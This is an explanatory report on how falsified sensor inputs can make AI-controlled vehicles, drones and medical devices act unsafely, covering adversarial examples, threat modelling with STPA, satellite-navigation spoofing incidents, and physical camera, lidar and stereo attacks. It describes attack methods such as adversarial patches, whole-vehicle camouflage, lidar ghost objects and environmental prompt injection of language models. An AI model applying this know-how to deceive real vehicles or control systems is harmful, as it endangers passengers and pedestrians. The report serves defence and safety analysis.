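# How Manipulated Inputs Make AI-Controlled Systems Act Unsafely, and How to Defend Them

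## How a control loop uses a learned model, and how its inputs can be falsified

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, estimates its situation, chooses an action and acts. Engineers call the physical thing under control, such as a car, a robot arm or a generator, the plant. In a thermostat, the estimating step is trivial because the thermometer reading is the estimate. Finding a pedestrian in a camera image is harder, so cars, drones and robots now usually use a perception model, a learned model that turns raw sensor data into descriptions of the world such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead". The rest of the loop acts on those descriptions. An adversary who controls part of the model's input can therefore move the plant without touching its motors or brakes.

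### Once round the loop

A self-driving car is a convenient example because its control loop has named stages with fairly clear boundaries. The loop begins with the sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a robotaxi operator's account of its own system, describes the roles of three. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape by timing the return of laser pulses. Cameras capture information that only colour and print convey, such as road signs and the state of a traffic light. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Satellite positioning and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, add the car's location and motion.

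The perception model comes next. The review paper *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes a typical detector, which takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Given a cloud of lidar points, a detector returns boxes in three dimensions. Cars with several sensors also fuse their data, either by combining the raw data before detection or by matching the boxes afterwards. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points out that passing on only a box and a label leaves out the surrounding scene, which might have helped a later stage to decide.

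A tracker then links detections of the same object across successive frames, and a prediction module uses this history to estimate the object's motion over the next few seconds. A localization module places the car on its map. The planner uses all this information to pick a trajectory, and the controller converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. As the car moves, the sensors record a slightly different scene.

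Drones and ground robots share this basic structure, but with a different emphasis. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that drones depend heavily on the inertial unit to stay level. The low-level controller in PX4, a common drone autopilot, runs 400 times a second, and the trajectory-following controllers run 100 to 250 times a second. Cars rely more on tracking other road users and predicting their movements.

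Every stage in this chain treats the previous stage's output as correct. Khan and colleagues call this the pipeline's critical trust assumption, and it is why a small falsehood in an early stage can have large effects in later ones. If the perception model returns an empty list, the planner has no second view of the road to check it against unless the designers built one in.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

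The design just described is modular. In the alternative, end-to-end design, one network takes in sensor data and outputs either a steering angle and a speed or a path to follow. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following vehicle from 1989 that Kapse describes. Its network had 29 hidden units, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarser laser range image, and output the curvature of the turn. In Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026), Raquel Urtasun, who heads a self-driving truck company, says black-box designs of this kind have become mainstream, particularly in driver-assistance systems that keep a human on board.

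A modular system is easier for a defender to inspect because it passes on readable intermediate results, such as "no vehicle ahead", which an engineer or a second program can compare with a radar echo. A pure end-to-end network outputs only a command such as "steer two degrees left", and nobody can identify the misreading of the scene behind it. An attacker of such a network tries to cause a wrong action rather than the detection of a false object. *UniAda* (2026), for instance, searches for one faint alteration that disturbs both steering and speed across a whole sequence of images. There is less evidence on these attacks, since most attack studies still concern modular systems and researchers have only recently begun to test end-to-end ones, according to *AD²* (2026).

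Real products don't always fit neatly into either the modular or the end-to-end category. A Waymo researcher quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that "end-to-end" describes a training method, not an architecture, since engineers can train several modules jointly by sending error signals back through all of them. Waymo's own cars work this way, and their modules exchange learned vectors that no human can read. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the modules also output explicit objects and road elements, so that a separate layer can check a proposed trajectory while the car drives. A Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), describes how NVIDIA pursues a similar goal by running a conventional stack alongside a reasoning end-to-end stack, with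 an arbitration layer that chooses between their trajectories. A useful assessment of a given product therefore identifies which human-readable intermediate outputs it produces and whether anything checks them.

### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a learned model gives a wrong output. Formally, let *f* be the model, *x* an input and *y* the correct output, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*. Let *D* be the set of changes the attacker is able or allowed to make. The attacker looks for a change *d* in *D* such that

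*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*.

A targeted attack must meet a stricter condition, because *f*(*x* + *d*) has to equal a particular wrong answer *t* that the attacker chooses. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the problem this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest *d*, measured by Euclidean length, that produced a chosen label while keeping every pixel within its valid range.

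The practical meaning of this definition depends mostly on *D*, the set of changes available to the attacker. If the attacker can edit the digital image, *D* may contain every change that moves each pixel by less than some small amount ε. If the attacker can only stick a printed pattern on a lorry, *D* contains large changes confined to a small area, and the same pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. A result for one set is weak evidence about the other. When the output is a number instead of a label, "wrong" also has to be defined. *UniAda* reports its success rate at four thresholds for how far steering and speed must deviate, and a reader who sees only one such figure needs to know which threshold it used.

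Why should a tiny change be able to flip the answer at all? The clearest account comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it needs only a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. A total above zero means "pedestrian", a total below zero means "no pedestrian". Now raise each input by ε where its weight is negative and lower it by ε where its weight is positive. Every one of these changes pushes the total down. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the total falls by

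ε × *m* × *n*.

Suppose an image has one million values between 0 and 1, the weights have size 0.001, and each value changes by ε = 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The total falls by 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10, so a clear score of +4 for "pedestrian" becomes −6. Nobody looking at the picture would notice, because no pixel has changed much.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the individual changes mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift in the total grows with the square root of *n* and here is about 0.01. The aligned change shifts the total a thousand times as much. Ordinary testing misses this problem because a model that tolerates rain, grain and sensor noise can still fail when someone chooses a change to cause an error.

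Experimental results agree with the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of normal images and 99% of images altered by moving each pixel a quarter of its range, a visible change that still left the digits readable to people. Szegedy and colleagues compared aimed distortions with random noise. About half the images were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but none were under aimed distortions roughly a sixteenth as large.

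Whether the explanation also applies to deep networks is less settled, because they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it does, because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. A change computed as if the network were linear made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST, mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that help predict the label but do not match what people perceive. Whatever the cause, the weakness appears in many architectures, so it is not a defect of one product. Having the planner ignore low-confidence detections would not reliably protect the system, since a false detection can have a high confidence score.

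Researchers had fooled linear spam filters by 2004. In 2013, Szegedy's group and another led by Battista Biggio independently found general methods for misleading neural networks. A year later, researchers attributed this weakness to the networks' linear behavior. Physical attacks soon followed, including printed eyeglass frames that defeated face recognition and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs.

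### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues' definition also includes knowledge of the training data and any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand such queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

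An attacker who lacks access to the model can use a transfer attack, which means making adversarial examples for a substitute model and presenting them to the real one. This works because models trained for the same task tend to make related mistakes. The success rate varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested examples made for one of six digit classifiers on the others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%.

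Critics often object that no real attacker would have the white-box access some papers assume, and *AD²* makes this objection to much of the work on end-to-end driving. The objection is fair as a comment on likelihood, but Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to test against the worst case. Secrecy is also a weak basis for a safety argument, because an attacker can buy the same car and study it. Khan and colleagues found that assumptions about access differ by sensor. Black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while most attacks on lidar and radar assume inside knowledge.

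### Four ways to falsify an input

The simplest way to falsify an input is to alter the scene. The sensor works correctly, but an attacker has arranged what it senses to mislead the system. *SoK* (2022), an earlier review of attacks on driving AI, sorts these attacks by whether they change an object's texture, shape or position. Researchers have altered stop signs, road surfaces, clothes and billboards, and in one case flew a board on a drone so that a lidar detector missed the vehicle ahead. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that causes the system to make an error when a camera sees it. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that does not exist.

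Sensor spoofing sends a sensor a false physical signal that it accepts as real, without changing the scene itself. The signal can be laser pulses timed to look like lidar returns, radio waves that imitate a radar echo, counterfeit satellite signals, or sound that disturbs an inertial unit. Physics limits what the attacker can do. For lidar, the obstacles Zhang and colleagues list include the viewing angle, the number of false points an attacker can inject, and timing checks in newer hardware.

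An attacker can also leave the scene and sensor alone and alter the data on its way to the model. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) gives the example of injecting messages into a car's CAN bus, the shared wiring over which its computers communicate. Malicious software on the vehicle can also alter the data. The attacker must first break into the system, but then has the largest set *D* of all, because the false values no longer have to pass through a lens or an antenna. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity, but someone securing a control loop has to address them too, because the planner receives the same false list of objects however it arose.

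Attackers can also give deceptive instructions to a language model in a control loop. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Environmental prompt injection is text placed in a scene, such as on a sign, so that a model treats it as an instruction. The camera image may be accurate, because the words really are on the sign, but the model fails by treating them as a command. Some control loops already include language models. Waymo's driving system has one that can prompt the car to take another route, for example when a vehicle is burning ahead. *GPT-6 Astra boucle un parcours de près de 130 m*, written in French, describes a September 2026 experiment in which a general-purpose language model drove a real car around a short course by calling three functions: one to observe, one to set steering and speed, and one to stop. The experiment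 involved no attack, and a human kept a foot over the brake.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, and 41 of them manipulated what the sensors receive, through altered objects or false signals. In a training-time backdoor, an attacker tampers with the training so that a chosen pattern later triggers a wrong output. This is a separate problem because the model is corrupt before it receives any input.

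### Why feedback matters

In a control loop, a model's mistake leads to an action, the action changes the plant, and the changed plant produces the next input. An image classifier's mistake doesn't affect its next input in this way.

A control loop repeatedly updates its view of the world, which often helps the defender because a later update can correct an error. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and its perception model runs 20 times a second. If the model misses a pedestrian in a single frame, the car travels 0.75 m before the next frame corrects the error. If it misses the pedestrian for two seconds, the car travels 30 m. The same attack on the same model can therefore be harmless or fatal, depending on how long it lasts. Slow loops are more vulnerable because they make fewer corrections. The language model in the French report worked command by command, and its first run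 ended after 67 m when it misjudged a bend. Its second run succeeded with shorter, slower movements, which gave it more chances to correct itself per metre.

The stages between perception and action can remove an error or amplify it. A tracker can discard a false object that appears in a single frame, but if the object appears in most frames, the tracker fills the gaps and reports it as continuously present. Zhang and colleagues analyze a lidar example. Making a ghost vehicle appear within 5 m of a moving car, close enough to force hard braking directly, is difficult against modern sensors. A moving ghost at medium range is easier to create. The tracker gives it a history, the prediction module extends its path into the car's, and the planner brakes hard to avoid a predicted collision with a vehicle that does not exist.

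Errors can also compound. If a false lane marking makes a car steer slightly left, the next image is taken from further left, where the true lane looks different and the model may have had less training. The next steering command is based on that image. Whether the loop recovers depends on how strongly the true measurements correct the error and how long the false ones continue.

Recorded data cannot show how a car's actions change what happens next. Waymo compares replaying a recorded drive to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. Attack research that uses recordings has the same limit. A study that alters recorded frames can count how often the perception model errs, but the next frame shows the same stretch of road whether or not the car would have braked.

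## Listing the dangerous false conditions and who could create them

An attacker could make a perception model report thousands of false conditions, but most would do no harm. For example, a car that mistakes a parked van for a parked lorry drives on as before. Someone securing a control loop can save a lot of work by starting with the actions that would hurt somebody, working back to the false conditions that would trigger them, and then identifying who could create those conditions.

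### From an unsafe action back to a false belief

Safety engineers have a standard method for this, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides into four steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. The analyst then draws the system as control loops, identifies the control actions that could produce a hazard, and works out what might cause each one. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it when it is needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

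A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that needs 0.5 s to react and can brake at 7 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop. It covers 13.9 × 0.5 = 6.9 m before it starts braking and *v*²/2*a* = 13.8 m while braking, where *v* is its initial speed and *a* is its deceleration. The loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is that the car is closer to a pedestrian in its path than its stopping distance. Braking can go wrong in all four ways. The car may not brake for the pedestrian at all, or may brake hard on a clear road with another vehicle close behind. It may start braking with less than 21 m left. It may also brake in time but release the brakes before it has stopped.

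All four descriptions concern the true state of the road. The car's beliefs come in at the last step, as a cause. Leveson and Thomas call a controller's internal picture of the world its process model. It can be wrong because incoming information is false, arrives late or never arrives, because the controller misreads correct information, or because the design never supplied the information. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft computer that disables a thruster in mid-air because it wrongly believes the craft is on the ground. Such an error can occur without an attacker. To cover security as well, the analyst also asks how an adversary could inject, spoof, alter or block the information behind the belief.

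For the car at 50 km/h, working backwards gives a short list.

| False belief | Action it causes | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The road is clear | The car does not brake | The belief lasts until a person or vehicle is less than 21 m ahead |
| There is an obstacle ahead | The car brakes hard | Another vehicle follows within about 21 m, if its driver takes 1.5 s to react and brakes equally hard |
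| The obstacle is farther away than it is | The car brakes too late | The error is larger than the spare distance |
| The speed limit is 80 km/h, not 50 | The car speeds up | The car can see less than 46 m ahead, its stopping distance at 80 |
| The car is somewhere other than its true position | The car steers off its lane or misses a stop line | A 1.8 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side |

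The right-hand column shows how large or how long an error has to be to be dangerous. Suppose the perception model would normally detect a pedestrian at 40 m. The car then has 19 m to spare, so an attacker must hide the pedestrian for about 1.4 s, or 28 frames at 20 frames per second. If the car leaves braking to the last moment, even a small distance error is dangerous. An uncorrected error of *d* metres gives an impact speed of √(2*ad*), for errors up to the 13.8 m braking distance. That is 19 km/h for a 2 m error and 43 km/h for a 10 m error. The false speed limit becomes dangerous when somebody steps out. With a pedestrian 30 m ahead, the car stops in time from 50 km/h, but from 80 km/h it hits the pedestrian at about 55 km/h.

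Experimenters need thresholds to decide what counts as an unsafe outcome. For example, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) defines one hazard as failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and another as driving too close to the lane lines, such as within 0.1 m.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, with a lidar detector running ten times a second. Its analysis and simulations put the shortest dangerous interruption in braking at 0.48 s, or five frames. The tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames. The approach lasts at most 55 frames.

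If a detector randomly misses one frame in ten, the chance that it misses at least 14 of 55 frames is about one in 1,200, assuming each miss is independent of the others. Salay and colleagues accept that assumption for rain but not for a car with a reflective surface, because the surface causes the same problem in every frame. An adversarial pattern could likewise cause all 14 misses in a row, so nobody can use the detector's ordinary error rate to calculate the risk under attack.

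### Systems whose beliefs are harder to list

The table is easy to draw up for a modular car, which explicitly represents obstacles and speed limits. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that conventional STPA treats an end-to-end driving model as a single black-box controller, which hides errors inside it. They divide the model into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, and extend the analysis back to data collection and training. This works only for end-to-end models with separable parts. With one undivided network, the analyst can only list unsafe actions and test which inputs produce them. Kou and colleagues' list of motorway driving hazards also includes one that is easy to forget, failing to hand over control safely when the system degrades. An attacker might try to trigger that handover.

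Medical devices raise a different difficulty because the company that trains the model often controls none of the equipment or connections that supply its inputs. Patients and clinics combine the model with other makers' equipment after purchase. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an example in which a glucose meter sends readings to a phone, the phone passes them to a learned model in the cloud, and the model predicts an insulin dose for a pump or for the patient to inject. An attacker could alter a reading in the meter, on the wireless link, in the phone or on the way to the cloud, and a falsely high reading could lead to an overdose.

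Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to search for such routes, and tested it on five devices cleared by the US regulator. On average, 63.2% of the known vulnerabilities it retrieved were relevant, so a person still has to discard more than a third of them. This figure doesn't measure how many real weaknesses the tool missed.

### Building the threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can access. The March 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It distinguishes three goals: making the model give wrong outputs (integrity attacks), denying people timely use of it (availability attacks), and extracting information about the model or its training data (privacy attacks). Most of the false conditions in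 the table come from integrity attacks.

Availability matters more in a control loop than in a service such as photo sorting. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which use up a model's computing resources through ordinary queries. If such an attack delayed the car's perception by 0.5 s, the car would travel another 6.9 m before stopping, even if every detection were correct. A privacy attack can help an attacker prepare, since someone who extracts a copy of the model can then plan a white-box attack on it.

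Four of the six capabilities in the taxonomy involve tampering with the training data, its labels, the model or its source code. The other two are control over the data the model receives in use and the ability to send it queries. An attacker needs only control over the input to deceive a deployed perception model, though queries make this easier. The taxonomy has no separate headings for cost, physical proximity or the need to stay unnoticed, because it covers learned models in general. These factors often determine who would try to attack a machine on a public road, so an analyst should add them.

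| | Passer-by with a printed sign | Attacker with laser equipment | Intruder on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely aim | Prank, protest or a crash at one spot | Stopping or harming a chosen vehicle | Extortion or sabotage |
| Knowledge | Almost none for a plain fake sign; access to a similar model for an adversarial patch | How the sensor times and checks its pulses | The vehicle's software and internal messages |
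| Access | Any place the cameras can see | A line of sight to the sensor while the attack lasts | A remote connection, a supplier or a compromised device |
| Cost | Low, especially if someone else designed the pattern | Specialist hardware and practice | High for the first vehicle, possibly low for the next thousand |
| Need to stay unnoticed | The sign must look harmless to people for as long as it is up | The attacker must stay nearby, but perhaps only for seconds | The intruder must stay hidden throughout the preparation |
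| False beliefs within reach | Road clear, obstacle ahead, wrong speed limit | Mainly obstacle ahead, sometimes road clear | All five |

A plain fake sign needs a different defence from an adversarial patch. If someone puts up a convincing "80" sign in a 50 zone, the perception model reads it correctly, so training the model to resist adversarial examples does not help. Checking the reading against a map of speed limits might help.

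Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026) lists a robotaxi's entry points, including dozens of electronic control units, high-speed networking, a cloud connection, sensors and AI models. A printed sign affects only the cars that pass it, but a network intruder who finds a flaw shared by a whole fleet can falsify many vehicles' inputs at once from another country.

### What has happened outside laboratories

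Satellite navigation provides by far the largest record of deliberately disrupted inputs. Jamming overwhelms the satellites' weak signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position, while spoofing substitutes counterfeit signals that make it report a false position. *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* (Kassas) reports that jamming and spoofing incidents affecting civil aviation rose by about 500% between January and August 2024. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites a researcher's estimate that about 900 flights are affected each day.

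In the cockpit, spoofing creates two of the false beliefs in the table. The map may place the aircraft miles from its true path, and the ground proximity system may sound a pull-up warning when the aircraft is at a safe height. One pilot told Hunt that pilots have begun to silence that alarm. The head of the international pilots' federation fears that crews will stop trusting it. If they did, false "obstacle ahead" warnings would lead them to miss a real obstacle.

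Ships have had similar trouble. When the Iran war began on 28 February 2026, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region in one day, according to the shipping intelligence firm Windward, cited in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Some ships appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. *GPS Jamming Explained* (Shukla, 2026) reports that Windward's count had passed 1,650 by 7 March. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, logged only 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and 3 March, so these totals depend heavily on the counting method.

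Physical damage is easier to establish in individual cases. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after false GPS positions disoriented its crew, and the salvage took more than five weeks.

Some incidents in these counts disrupted GPS without supplying false data. When about fifty aircraft lost reliable GPS for some twenty minutes over the Netherlands in November 2026, air traffic control thought jamming was the likely cause. Seven aircraft bound for Schiphol reported problems and landed safely on backup systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Many of the civilian victims were not the intended targets, since militaries mostly interfere with these signals to stop drones and missiles. Criminals, however, do use spoofing deliberately. Kassas mentions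 a highway theft of US$1 million worth of tequila in which the thieves used it.

None of these accounts involves a learned model, since a satellite receiver calculates its position from signal travel times using fixed arithmetic. The cases still show that falsified feedback can mislead crews and automatic warning systems on a large scale, and that independent instruments often limit the harm.

Robotaxis rely on learned models, but the people who obstruct them have mostly not needed to deceive those models. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo with three passengers inside, punching its windows and threatening to kill them. The car detected him correctly and stayed put, because it does not drive off while someone is standing close. Waymo's support staff would not direct it away. The attack lasted about six minutes, according to Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car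 during an anti-robot attack*. Waymo called it a "rare occurrence". In STPA terms, the car's belief that someone was close was true, and the unsafe action came from a rule that treats stopping as always safe. In The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024), four passengers described harassment or threats. One of them, a woman, did not know how to reroute her car while pursuers followed her home.

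A few cases come closer to falsifying the input. Griffith also reports that in 2024 a man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped robotaxi with passengers inside. The Auto Wire mentions people putting traffic cones in front of robotaxis or on their hoods. A model that detects such a cone is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the road is closed. The prankster in Fortune's headline brought 50 Waymos to one street by having people order them.

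Attackers have fooled deployed learned models in fields other than plant control. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures in the second half of 2020. They also report that researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring.

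### Why there are so few known attacks on learned perception

In 2021 the EU's cybersecurity agency and its research centre described attacks on the AI in vehicles as confined to theory and laboratories. In that report, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues warned that wider automation could quickly change this. Waymo now operates in 11 large US cities, yet none of the vehicle incidents above involved an adversarial patch or a false lidar echo. Meanwhile, Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning posted to one preprint server from 2021 to July 2024. Most of these have nothing to do with vehicles, but Khan and colleagues' narrower review of driving perception covered 48 attack studies.

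One explanation is that attackers have had little reason to try. Anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, and a thief gains nothing from a crash. The phishing case supports this explanation, since those attackers had a financial motive and still chose the crudest method that worked. If this is right, attacks may not stay rare. Engineers had known for decades that satellite signals were easy to fake, but interference became a major problem for civil aircraft and ships only after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave militaries a strong motive.

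The other explanation is that attacks happen and nobody recognizes or reports them. A patch that hides a pedestrian for a second leaves a missed detection in the car's log that looks much like an ordinary error, and the attacker can remove the patch. Interference with satellite navigation is easier to count because ships and aircraft broadcast their positions, so outsiders can see when a ship's reported position jumps to an airport. Nobody outside a robotaxi company has a comparable view of what its cars detect.

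Public incident databases do not fill that gap. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026) classes the obstruction of a robotaxi as an AI incident, although the car perceived its attackers correctly. Counting such entries would not show how often anyone deceived a model. For similar reasons, Dede and colleagues called for the car industry to handle AI security incidents better.

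Low incentive seems to explain the absence of known deliberate crashes better than concealment does, because a series of them would be hard to hide. It is a weaker explanation for the absence of known brief or failed attempts, which could easily pass for ordinary errors. The lack of confirmed cases therefore doesn't justify a probability of zero in a risk assessment. Obstruction and false satellite positions belong near the top of the list because they already happen. Defenders have to judge patches and laser spoofing by their cost and by what experiments show they can do.

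## How cameras and lidar are made to report what is not there

Experiments on deceiving cameras and lidar range from editing image files to aiming lasers at a moving car, and an attack that works in one setting may fail in another. In digital tests, researchers alter recorded data, while in simulations, software renders the whole scene. Physical tests use real objects and sensors, indoors or on a closed road. A few studies have attacked equipment that anyone can buy.

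### Why a patch has to work from many viewpoints

How a printed patch appears in a camera image depends on distance, angle and light. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 60 cm road sign is 60 pixels wide at 10 m, with each pixel covering 1 cm. At 40 m the sign is only 15 pixels wide and each pixel covers 4 cm, so finer detail blurs away. A slanted view squeezes the pattern, and low sun changes its colours. A pattern computed from a single photograph often stops working under these changes.

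Attackers get round this by optimising over many views at once, a method known as expectation over transformation. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, set out the formula. The attacker chooses a collection *T* of viewing changes *t*, such as a tilt combined with dimmer light, and looks for the altered sign *x′* that minimises

the average, over all *t* in *T*, of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x′*)), *y′*).

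Here *f* is the model, *y′* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and *L* is a penalty that shrinks as the model's output approaches *y′*. A second condition limits how different the altered sign may look from the original. Changes have to be fairly strong to work after printing and from a distance, so Morgulis and colleagues kept theirs to shades of grey that people could mistake for wear or sun damage.

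The researchers designed the signs on their own classifiers and expected fewer than 5% of them to fool a system they could not inspect. In drive-by tests, printed signs did fool the sign recognition of a production car. This is one of the few camera results on a commercial product.

### Hiding, appearing and misreading

An attack with a low average penalty can still fail in some views, and those failures matter more for a hiding attack than for an appearing attack. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and keeps those whose confidence exceeds a threshold. To hide a car, a patch must push all of the car's boxes below the threshold for long enough to matter (at least 14 frames in Salay and colleagues' example of a stopped vehicle). An appearing attack needs only one box above the threshold, at a place the attacker chooses, though it must also last for several frames to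 get past a tracker.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey physical attacks that make detectors miss real objects or report false ones. One group stuck a printed patch on a car's hood, and YOLOv3, a widely used detector, missed the car indoors and outdoors. Another group made posters that blend into the road surface and cause detectors to report a nonexistent object. Attackers can also show a pedestrian or a speed limit on an electronic display.

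Some attacks make a system misread an object it has detected, and a few need only light. Researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign. Another attack, GhostStripe, uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Because many cameras record an image row by row, the flicker leaves stripes across the picture. A third attack uses reflective patches that look harmless by day and interfere with sign recognition only when a car's headlights hit them.

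Commercial products do not always behave like the models in research papers. Some published attacks achieve 100% success against a particular function of a commercial sign-recognition system but do not carry over to others, according to daily.dev's brief summary of work from a 2025 security conference. The summary attributes much of the difference to "spatial memorization", a design in which the system remembers signs. If the system stores a sign after one correct reading, an attack meant to hide that sign has to prevent every correct reading. The same memory would help an attack that makes a nonexistent sign appear, because a single false reading could persist.

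### Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle

A flat patch disappears from view when the car carrying it turns, so recent studies cover the car's whole body with a pattern. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) uses a pattern that makes the detector's error in locating the car grow as the viewpoint changes. Over three successive frames, the detected centre of the car shifted by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m. The shift in the third frame ranged from 0.39 to 0.70 m, depending on the detector and the type of car.

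A car in the middle of its lane has more than half a metre to spare on each side, so an error of that size would not by itself make it appear to leave the lane. The error is dangerous because it grows over time. A prediction module projects that growth forward and forecasts that the car will cut in, and simulated planners often braked hard in response. These tests used recorded driving scenes with the camouflage rendered onto the vehicles. The attack also depends heavily on knowing the model. When Ju and colleagues tried patterns on detectors other than the one they had optimised against, the largest final shift was 0.13 m. Optimising over varied viewing conditions also strengthened the attack, and the final shift against one detector fell from 0.68 to 0.43 m without it.

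In October, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported a camouflage that mainly hides the car, in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*. The models they attacked combine several camera images into one internal overhead map of the surroundings, and the camouflage corrupts that map where the car should be. In simulation, average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.618 to 0.191 for the model they had optimised the camouflage against and from 0.721 to 0.285 for a related model.

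Lyu and colleagues then stuck the printed pattern on a full-size Audi and photographed it with a six-camera rig. They tested three models that they had not used to design the pattern. On average, the pattern eliminated 51% of the detections these models made when the car had normal paint, compared with about 36% for the best earlier camouflage.

Those percentages may overstate how many cars were hidden, because Lyu and colleagues count a car as detected only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover. If a correctly sized box for a 1.8 m wide car slides sideways by *d* metres, that ratio is (1.8 − *d*)/(1.8 + *d*), which drops below one half once *d* exceeds 0.6 m. Some of the "hidden" cars may therefore have been reported slightly out of place, much as in the May study, and for a planner a 0.7 m position error is very different from a missing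 car.

### Repeated stripes and stereo depth

Two cameras side by side can measure distance because a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the distance between the cameras and *d* the shift in pixels, the object's distance is *fB*/*d*. With *f* = 1,000 and *B* = 0.3 m, an object 10 m away shifts by 30 pixels. The computer finds the shift by matching details between the two images.

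Repeating stripes make the two images from a stereo camera match about equally well at several shifts. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as a matching cost that is about the same at shift *d* as at *d* + *ns*, where *s* is the width of one repeat in pixels and *n* is any whole number. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels and the correct shift is 30, shifts of 20 and 40 fit as well. A shift of 20 puts an object that is 10 m away at 15 m, and a shift of 40 puts it at 7.5 m.

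The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team tested several stereo sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models, and found this weakness in all of them. The researchers used both simulation and tests of a real vehicle at the university's facility. Rampazzi points out that an ordinary striped fence can cause the same error, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker.

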